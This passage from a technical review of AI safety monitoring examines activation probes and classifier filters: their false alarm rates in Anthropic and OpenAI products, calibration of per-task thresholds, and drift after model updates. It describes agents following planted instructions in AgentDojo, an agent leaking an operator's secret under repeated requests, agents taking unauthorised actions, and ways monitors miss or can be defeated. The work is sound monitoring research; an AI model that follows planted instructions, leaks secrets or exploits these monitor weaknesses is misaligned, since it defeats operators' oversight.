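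The study also shows how much the choice of harmless examples matters. Besides the new method, it tests a version of the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, the maximum of rolling means. The scores below measure the area under the curve only for false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, on a logarithmic scale, so that low rates count for more than in the usual AUROC. A perfect probe gets 100:

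| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks and ordinary chats | Biology conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling means | 93.4 | 19.6 |
| He and colleagues' method | 96.0 | 68.3 |

Both probes separate attacks from ordinary chats well. When the harmless conversations are also about biology, the first probe nearly fails and the second does much worse. The harmful conversations also differ between the two tests, so part of the drop may come from dangerous requests that are less obvious. Still, an operator who tests a filter only on ordinary chats could badly underestimate how often it will interrupt biologists.

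He and colleagues acknowledge that their method still struggles with long expert conversations, where technical terms appear throughout. They tested it only on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the improvement may be different on Claude. They also did not test attackers who know about the probe and adapt to it, so their results don't show whether internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, as Anthropic claims. The red-teaming of Anthropic's system doesn't show this either, because participants attacked the probe and the second classifier together.

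### Handing the question to a weaker model

Anthropic handles alarms differently for Claude Fable 5. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system notifies the user. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

The 5 percent is a share of sessions, while the earlier filter's 0.05 percent is a share of exchanges. A session can contain many exchanges, and a single alarm is enough for the whole session to count. If every session had 20 exchanges and alarms were independent, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of exchanges, which is five times the earlier rate rather than a hundred times. Alarms probably cluster in the sessions of people who work in these fields, so the true share of exchanges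 could be higher.

Under the break-even formula from the second section, a higher false positive rate is tolerable when the filter's response is milder. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the filter can raise ten times as many false alarms for the same total harm to users. A correct alarm may also do less good, since a malicious user still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give. Anthropic argues that this user gains nothing beyond what the weaker model already offered. In its tests, Fable 5.1 with the fallback performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

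The weaker model may be almost as good for someone who asks about a blood test, but a drug developer who chose Fable 5 for its abilities in biology loses those abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

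The 85 percent figure shows how broad the first filter was, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for the new classifier, saying only that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content. Another way to limit the harm from false alarms is to exempt people whose work requires asking about such content. Anthropic exempted some users from its weapons classifiers in 2025, and now offers verified life scientists less restrictive filters.

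Anthropic says the filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. In effect, the company sets the threshold low enough that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic's definition of a false alarm also affects the false positive rate. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses, and it means to block the first two. A professional who tests a client's network with permission falls into the second group, so Anthropic counts blocking them as correct, although they have done nothing wrong. A false positive rate based on these categories would therefore be lower than one that counted every legitimate user who gets a weaker answer.

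Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model is better at cyber tasks. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the filter still triggers more often than the one on Claude Opus 5. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without narrowing the margin. The drop also comes partly from new rules that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where finding them helps attackers more.

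Anthropic tested the new filter on cyber-related sessions from live traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5. This test is more relevant than the flag rate across all traffic because it covers the people the filter is most likely to interrupt.

For one test of its blocking filter, Anthropic took examples of vulnerability searches from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test excluded any request those probes missed. If the filter misses the same kinds of requests, its measured detection rate will be too high.

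### Which of these filters read activations

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 describes the classifiers only as "separate AI systems", which could mean they read nothing but text. The system card for Fable 5.1 is more specific about the cyber filter. A probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then considers the probe's result when deciding whether to block the conversation.

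This is the same basic arrangement as in the weapons filter of Cunningham and colleagues, but the probe's task is easier because it only has to recognise the topic. The second classifier helps to separate attacks from ordinary security work. The probe is therefore expected to flag harmless security questions, and a flag affects the user only if the second stage also leads to a block.

It is less clear whether the biology filter reads activations. Anthropic calls its classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems" and doesn't mention activations when describing how they work. They may well include a probe, since Anthropic presents Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier work, but this is an inference. The figures for biology fallbacks can't count as evidence about activation probes until Anthropic says what the classifier reads.

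OpenAI also uses internal readings in its cyber filters. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company added "activation classifiers to detect cyberabuse" to the safeguards for GPT-5.6 and built on these improvements for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't describe the classifiers' design or give their false positive, detection or flag rates. It also reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures measure the models' own refusals.

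OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A short delay may go unnoticed while a stopped task can waste hours of work, so outsiders can't work out what error rate would be acceptable for an activation classifier without knowing which of these responses it can trigger.

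## Alarms on agents that take many steps

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running programs and sending messages. A probe can score every step, and one alarm may stop the whole task. The rate of false alarms per task therefore matters most to operators, but researchers often measure the rate per step. Gao's October 2026 audit tested activation probes in four settings. The probes ranked cases well, but none met the audit's requirements for a usable alarm.

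### From steps to tasks

Suppose a harmless task has n steps and each step has a false positive rate of p. If the errors are independent, the chance that no step raises an alarm is (1 − p)^n, so

false positive rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Steps in the task | 5% per step | 0.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39.4% |

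Real errors are rarely independent. A probe that reacts to some word in the task description may raise an alarm at every step of that task and at no step of another. If we assume nothing about how the errors are related, we can only say that

p ≤ false positive rate per task ≤ min(1, n × p)

Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on a fraction p of steps, and each task has n steps. The fraction of tasks with at least one false alarm is p if every step of an affected task raises one, and n × p if no task has more than one. For ten-step tasks and a 5 percent rate per step, it could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent. Testing more steps doesn't narrow this range, because the rate per step is the same at both ends.

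An operator can avoid the problem by counting alarms per task instead of per step. Each task gets the highest score of any of its steps, and a harmless task counts as one false alarm if that score exceeds the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for model outputs produced step by step. They choose the threshold from whole sequences, so they don't need to know how errors at different steps are related. Their scores come mostly from separate models that check the text, but the method works just as well with a probe.

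The right unit can also be larger than one run of a task. If software retries a task up to ten times and a person must investigate any alarm, the operator should count alarms over all the attempts together.

### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

To choose a threshold, an operator can run the probe on m harmless tasks and raise an alarm only when a new task scores higher than all of them. This threshold may still be too low if the m tasks happened to have unusually low scores. Let α be the highest false positive rate the operator will accept, and let t be the score that a share α of all harmless tasks exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m tasks scored below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below δ, the operator needs

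m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The formula is older than language-model monitoring. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the same 59 for a 5 percent limit, though it swaps the numbers in its other two examples and lists 45 units for a 10 percent limit. With fewer units than the minimum, no threshold can guarantee the limit, because, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if the highest harmless score can't guarantee it, a lower one can't either.

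Counting by the task also reduces the number of independent samples needed for certification. For a task of 100 independent steps, a 5 percent rate per task means about 0.05 percent per step. Certifying the step rate would take about 5,840 independent steps, but certifying the task rate directly takes 59 tasks.

Schirmer and colleagues also test a method that needs fewer harmless sequences but gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false positive rate within the limit on average, over all the sets of sequences an operator might have collected. For a 5 percent limit, 19 harmless sequences are enough. But an operator has only one set, and with 19 sequences there is about a 38 percent chance that the actual false positive rate is above 5 percent.

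Both guarantees depend on future tasks resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and neither covers how many dangerous tasks the alarm will catch. A single harmless task with an extreme score can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the dangerous ones.

### Two settings where activations helped

One of Gao's settings uses the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. To create training data, they had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write user requests for each, in varied tones, lengths and languages. When they asked for requests directly, the label could be predicted from certain words, so they also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

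The researchers tested the probe on six existing datasets, including medical transcripts, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-4o label the examples, discarded ambiguous ones, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. This makes the test easier than live traffic, where borderline requests are common and high-stakes ones may be rare. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but the probe may still have learned GPT-4o's labelling habits. The probe was also still sensitive to single words. It rated a question about whether it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

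Gao probably used only the medical transcripts, because the published rates are all multiples of 1/302 and that collection has 302 test cases of each kind. The second setting is the refusal prediction described earlier. In both settings, Gao compared a monitor that reads only text with one that combines text and activations, and set thresholds to keep false positives below 5 or 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. The table gives detection rates, with the actual false positive rates in brackets:

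| Setting and limit | Text alone | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, 5% | 37.7% (0.3%) | 64.2% (0.7%) |
| High-stakes requests, 10% | 66.6% (5.0%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals, 5% | 61.3% (4.7%) | 71.9% (2.4%) |
| Refusals, 10% | 74.1% (11.8%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |

The gain of 26 percentage points on high-stakes requests is large, but it depends on only 69 harmless calibration cases. At the 5 percent limit, 69 cases are just enough to set the threshold at the highest harmless score, so one odd case may have made the text monitor perform worse. At the 10 percent limit, the gain could be due to chance.

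The evidence from refusals is stronger. Gao calibrated on 372 harmless requests, and using activations raised detection while lowering the false positive rate. Some test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that did not, detection at the 5 percent limit still rose from 62 to 71 percent.

### AgentDojo and the web agent

The other two settings involve agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools such as email and Slack, and some tool results contain instructions planted by an attacker. Gao's probe reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B on the first model call after the agent receives such a result, and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal.

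Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit. Of the 82 cases that reached the monitored point, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 had both. A case counts as a false alarm if at least one of its safe attempts raises an alarm.

A probe on activations averaged over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5 percent setting and only four at the 10 percent setting. The main probe, which uses only the last token, caught two at the 5 percent setting.

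The 31 mixed cases probably explain part of this failure. The probe reads the activations before the agent acts, so a safe and an unsafe attempt at the same case may look nearly alike. When the agent ignores the planted instruction, the attempt counts as harmless but can still have a high score. With 100 calibration cases, Gao could set the 5 percent threshold at the second-highest harmless score, so two such cases are enough to push the threshold above the scores of most unsafe attempts.

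The 10 percent setting failed differently:

| Monitor | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) |
| Last-token activation | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) |
| Both combined | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) |

The activation probe's false positive rate was almost twice the limit. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 percent, so the test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores. The text monitor also exceeded the limit, so the problem wasn't specific to activations.

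Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, and marks the AgentDojo result as having too little support because it had only 38. Two more cases would have made little difference, because a probe that really caught 10 percent of unsafe cases would miss all 38 only about 2 percent of the time.

The choice of ten attempts matters more. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the text monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases at the 5 percent setting and the combined monitor caught two, with no false alarms. The main figures therefore don't apply to an agent that runs each task once, and 14 cases are too few to estimate how well the alarm would work for such an agent.

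In the fourth setting, an agent operates customer-management software through a web browser, and the probe predicts before each action whether the task will fail. Its AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10 percent limit. Gao therefore set no threshold and marked this setting, too, as having too little evidence.

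### Whether activations hold more than the text

A fixed model computes its activations from the text it reads, so anyone with that text and the model could compute them too. They could then apply the probe, which means that the best possible classifier of the text is at least as good as the best possible probe. In the notation of information theory,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is the outcome, A the activation and O the text. Once we know O, A tells us nothing more about Y. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proved a version of this for grammar and the language model BERT, and Gao applies the argument to alarms.

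The argument leaves out how hard the text is to interpret. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains an opponent's plans but is useless until someone decrypts it. A large model's layers can do something similar to decryption by turning a long conversation into numbers from which a linear rule can compute the answer. A small text classifier would have to learn that whole conversion from a few thousand labelled examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) likewise shows that representations can make information easier to extract when training data are limited.

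A probe can therefore beat a text classifier, but only because the classifier is limited. On high-stakes requests, Gao's text monitor used only word patterns, whereas a language model monitor beat McKenzie and colleagues' best probe at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The argument also requires that the text monitor has access to everything the model saw. If it doesn't have access to the model's hidden reasoning, for example, the activations may well contain information the monitor lacks.

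Two other tests with agents found that activations had little advantage over text. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, predicted in advance that probes would beat text monitors during the first fifth of an agent's reasoning about a planted instruction. The prediction failed in all five settings. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.07 below to 0.03 above that of a trained word-based classifier.

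Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, report an AUROC of 0.94 for a probe that reads an agent's activations just before the agent takes an unauthorised action. But the probe beat a trained text classifier by only 0.007, and a language model that read the agent's reasoning did slightly better than the probe. The probe had a small but reliable lead of 0.034 over the text classifier earlier, right after the agent read the fact that made the action unauthorised, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.58, too low for a useful alarm.

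Neither text nor activations can predict what depends on later chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can resist a planted instruction in one run and follow it in the next. Jia and colleagues measured this by rerunning agents many times from the moment they read the instruction, and calculated

share fixed at reading = variance between cases / total variance

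The share of variance is 1 if each case ends the same way every time, and 0 if all cases have the same chance of going wrong. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with reasoning. With reasoning on, a probe that reads activations only at the moment of exposure could explain at most 62 percent of the variance, so to predict more, a monitor has to keep reading while the agent reasons.

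### Three levels of claim

Gao distinguishes three claims that researchers can make about a probe, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Settings that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | the probe ranks new cases well | AgentDojo, web agent |
| Predictive beyond text | activations improve on a text monitor that has the same information at the same moment | high-stakes requests, refusals |
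| Valid as an alarm | a threshold set on separate harmless units gives acceptable error rates on enough new ones | none |

A similar idea to the middle level appeared earlier in work on grammar. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring what a representation adds to a simpler baseline instead of comparing the accuracy of the two. Gao calls the corresponding level "restricted predictive value" because the result depends on which text monitor the probe must outperform.

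Gao counted a monitor as a valid alarm only if it caught at least 80 percent of target cases at both the 5 and the 10 percent limits. This requirement is somewhat arbitrary, and Gao doesn't present it as a universal standard. The refusal monitor caught 72 percent with 2.4 percent false positives, which could be very useful as the first stage of a cascade. The failure on AgentDojo is more serious because catching none or two of 38 cases would be inadequate for almost any purpose. Even a valid alarm wouldn't prove that stopping the agent does more good than harm, which Gao treats as a separate question.

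### An agent about to reveal a secret

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how the choice of alarm unit affects a probe that works well on single steps. In the experiment, one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. Another agent keeps asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. Just before each output, a linear probe predicts whether that output will contain the secret.

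Raghav set one threshold so that 5 percent of outputs raised an alarm in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. A stricter threshold allowed an alarm in only about one in 20 episodes (whole conversations) in which the agent kept refusing. The results for Qwen3-32B on new episodes were:

| | Threshold per output | Threshold per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking outputs caught | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
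| Leaking episodes caught by the first leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Flagged outputs that were real leaks | 31 of 129 (24%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Refusing episodes with an alarm | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |

The threshold per output is good enough for choosing which outputs a reviewer should check, since the reviewer would look at about four outputs for each leak caught. But if every alarm stopped the agent, 59 percent of the episodes in which the agent never gave in would be interrupted. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5 percent per output would interrupt about 69 percent of these episodes, given a typical 23 outputs per episode. The actual figure is a little lower because false alarms cluster in the same episodes.

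The 24 percent comes from a test in which about 2 percent of the outputs were leaks. If only one output in 10,000 were a leak, about one alarm in 670 would be correct at the same error rates.

The 26 percent figure for the stricter threshold is uncertain and probably too favourable. Raghav chose that threshold on the test episodes, and the 95 percent interval runs from 3 to 58 percent. A threshold chosen on the training episodes raised an alarm in 29 percent of the refusing test episodes instead of the intended 5 percent. Even if the threshold were chosen on separate episodes, 51 refusing episodes would be too few to certify a 5 percent limit, which takes 59.

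Adding a second check on the same text didn't help. When an alarm required both the probe and a text monitor to flag an output, the best combination caught nine leaking episodes, compared with ten for the probe alone. At such strict thresholds, the text monitors missed most leaks, so requiring both to agree discarded some of the probe's correct alarms. Raghav recommends sending flagged outputs to a reviewer with different information, or checking the drafted reply before the agent sends it.

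Most of the probe's advantage came from training on labelled examples. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for a language model without such training, but a word-based classifier trained on the same examples reached 0.96. The difference between the probe and this classifier could be due to chance.

The probe also flags disclosures that the operator permits. In additional episodes where the operator allowed sharing, it flagged at least 97 percent of the permitted disclosures that came right after the agent read the secret. When the other agent asked for the secret from the start, the probe flagged 61 percent of forbidden disclosures and 33 percent of permitted ones in later outputs. An operator whose agents are sometimes allowed to share secrets would therefore get many alarms about legitimate work.

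A filter that searches the finished output for the exact secret would have caught every leak in this experiment. A probe would be more useful if the agent reworded or encoded the secret, but Raghav didn't test such leaks.

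## A fixed threshold after the model is updated

Every threshold discussed so far was set for one version of a model. Developers release new versions every few months, and companies fine-tune models for their own products. If the new version's activations have the same length as the old one's, the old probe still runs on them, so an operator may leave it in place. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how this affects the false positive rate.

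### Eighteen tests of a 1 percent threshold

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1 percent of harmless prompts raised an alarm. They then applied the same probe weights and threshold to the updated model. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They tested two of these updates on two sets of prompts each, which gives 18 test cells in total.

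In the first phase, all seven updates start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Six of them turn it into a chat model, and the seventh replaces Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. The false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cells. The second phase covers four new versions of chat models and five single stages of the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Here the rate at least doubled in two of nine cells and fell by about 95 percent in another. In the other six, it changed less than twofold. Some examples:

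| Update | False positive rate, after / before | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, chat | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
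| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, chat | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first three rows use a different set of prompts from the last three, so their detection rates aren't comparable.

The false positive rate rose most for Mistral 7B, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. (The table shows a factor of 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim average the ratio over 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cells.

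The Mistral filter also caught about twice as many harmful prompts after the update, so whether the operator is worse off depends on the response to an alarm. At the invented prices from the second section, with 100 harmful prompts in a million, sending every alarm to a second check would gain the operator about $3,500 before the update and $350 after it. Blocking customers would lose about $198,000 before the update and $3 million after it.

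The new version of Mistral's chat model had the opposite effect. False alarms almost disappeared and the detection rate halved.

The two phases differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which kinds of update are riskier. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave chat models the bare prompt, without the markers and layout in which the models normally receive messages. In the second phase, they used the normal format and chose the updates by a rule written in advance, which they hadn't done in the first.

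The four new versions of chat models are the most relevant cases for someone who runs a chat product. The false positive rate at least doubled in one of them and fell by at least half in another. Four cases are too few to say how often this happens, and some of the updates also changed the default text placed before the user's message. The direction of the change may depend on how the probe combines tokens. For the chat version of Llama 3.1, the rate doubled when the probe averaged over the user's message, but fell by at least half when it read only the last position. The second test also chose the layer again, so the reading position may not be the only cause of the difference.

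### Why the ranking can survive

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1 percent. If the scores of harmful prompts have the same spread but a mean of 2, the AUROC is 0.92. Now let an update add the same amount to every score while the threshold stays put:

| Change in every score | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
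|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 20% | 0.92 |
| none | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |

Adding the same number to every score never changes which of two prompts scores higher, so the AUROC stays the same. But this shift can move many harmless prompts across the fixed threshold.

Strict thresholds are more sensitive to such a shift. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, a 5 percent rate grows by a factor of 2.5, a 1 percent rate by 3.4 and a 0.05 percent rate by 5.3. Shire and Kim's results fit this pattern. The rate changed at least twofold in 11 of the 18 cells with a 1 percent threshold and in 6 with a 5 percent threshold. An update can therefore most easily disrupt the filters that refuse requests.

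Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. With both changes, the new rate is

false positive rate = 1 − Φ((threshold − new mean) / new spread)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. If the mean stays at 0 but the spread grows by a fifth, a rate of 1 percent becomes 2.6 percent.

Shire and Kim checked this explanation by shifting and rescaling the old scores to match the new mean and spread. In the second phase, this predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 percent of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0 percent when they matched only the mean. The rate barely changed in many of these combinations, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the shares were 77.3 percent for matching both and 40.9 percent for matching only the mean. The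 mean and spread therefore explain most of the change in the false positive rate.

Safety training may move scores more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps, once on general instructions and once on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. At the worst layer, the false positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times its target after the safety training. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. This is plausible, but each result comes from a single training run.

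### When the ranking suffers too

Some updates do lower the AUROC. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only about 2 percent of cases. The three kinds of fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent of cases. Across all updates, drops of this size were most common for probes for personal data, occurring in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe.

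*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also reports losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after the small model Qwen2.5-3B was trained to refuse harmful requests. The three studies use different models, prompts and training data, so it is unclear which difference explains why the AUROC held up so well in Shire and Kim's tests. Part of the reason may be that Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer where the probe worked best, while Duan pooled six layers.

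The updated model's activations usually still encode the label even when the old probe works less well. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. The update had mostly changed the direction in which the activations encode the label.

But a change of direction needn't do much harm. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to eight successors. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If nothing else changes, a turn of 35 degrees still leaves cos 35°, or 82 percent, of the separation along the old direction. The probes' AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, and Tsatsos concludes that operators can reuse such probes.

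That conclusion holds for how the probes rank prompts, but an operator can't assume it holds for the alarms they raise. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos hadn't set that threshold to give a particular false positive rate, so the study can't show whether a threshold set that way would have kept that rate after the model was updated.

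### Checking for damage

An operator who has kept some prompts can run them through the new version before releasing it. Shire and Kim compared several such checks on 156 combinations of first-phase cell and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the false positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less:

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
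|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| False positive rate estimated from the mean and spread of stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of alarms on the same harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in how those prompts' scores are distributed | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which uses Duan's criteria, almost never raises an alarm here, for the reason the normal distributions above illustrate. Testing for any change in the scores raises too many alarms, because many changes don't affect how many prompts exceed the threshold.

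The estimate uses the formula from the previous part twice:

estimated change = [1 − Φ((threshold − new mean) / new spread)] / [1 − Φ((threshold − old mean) / old spread)]

Suppose the threshold is 2.33, the old mean is 0 and the old spread is 1. If the stored prompts have a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 1.1 in the new version, the estimated false positive rate is about four times as high as before. The check flags the update if the estimated rate is at least double or at most half the old rate.

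About two thirds of the combinations in this test were damaged. If only one update in ten did damage, about half of the check's alarms would be false at the same error rates. That would be tolerable here because a false alarm only leads to another measurement.

Comparing the activations themselves is less useful. The base versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a common similarity scale, where 1 means the same structure, yet the false positive rate more than tripled.

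Counting alarms directly seems the obvious method, but it takes many prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of harmless examples:

n ≈ 4 / (relative error² × false positive rate)

To measure a rate of 1 percent to within a quarter of its value, an operator needs about 6,400 harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 63 percent of the rate, which is small enough to notice a rise to 15 percent but too large to distinguish 1 percent from 1.5 percent. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the operator needs about 32,000 prompts even for a margin of half the rate. The estimate from mean and spread uses every score instead of only the few above the threshold, but it assumes that the highest scores roughly follow a normal distribution.

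A sudden rise to 15 percent would also show up in the flag rate on live traffic. But the operator couldn't tell from that rate alone whether the model or its users had changed, whereas with stored prompts only the model changes.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false positive rate has changed, the operator can keep the probe and use the stored prompts' new scores to set a new threshold, without any new labels. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells.

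Those are averages over many draws of the prompts. In a single draw of 1,000, the tenth-highest score sets a 1 percent threshold, so the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.7 percent. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on a few examples, shows the same problem with fewer prompts. After a 5 percent threshold was reset with 100 harmless prompts, the rates on new prompts were 4 to 9 percent.

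Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. For Mistral 7B, detection rose from 39.6 to 79.1 percent after the update because the probe raised many more alarms. Resetting the threshold to give the same false positive rate as before brought detection down to 35.1 percent, slightly worse than on the old model. An operator who wants a higher detection rate at that false positive rate needs to repair or retrain the probe.

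One possible repair is to learn a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, using unlabelled prompts run through both versions. In Duan's tests, this restored enough AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, and the false positive rate often remained wrong. In the first phase, it was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells with one mapping and in six with the other. An operator who repairs a probe this way still has to check its threshold.

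Live traffic is plentiful, but using it instead of stored prompts to reset the threshold can lower the detection rate. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that a constant share of traffic raises an alarm, and harmful prompts rise from 1 to 5 percent of traffic around the time of the update. The harmful prompts then take up most of the permitted alarms and push the threshold up. In Shire and Kim's simulation of this, the detection rate fell to between 21 and 32 percent. Stored prompts avoid this problem, though the operator needs to replace them occasionally as harmless traffic changes. Someone who tampers with the stored prompts or controls the update can defeat these checks and repairs.

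Operators with several thresholds can recalibrate the whole scale at each release. Berlin's method converts the scores so that 0.5 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and 0.3 to a rate of 1 percent. Software that uses the scores can then keep its thresholds when the model changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, the 0.1 percent setting flagged 0.1005 percent of 139,315 new harmless transactions. The conversion was accurate in this test, but the test used a single version of the detector and did not measure how well the method works over a series of real updates.

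### Different verdicts from the same model

Even with unchanged weights, two runs of a model on the same input can produce slightly different activations. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a processor handles at once.

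*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether such differences affect probes. It used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three number formats. The 768 probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or genuine.

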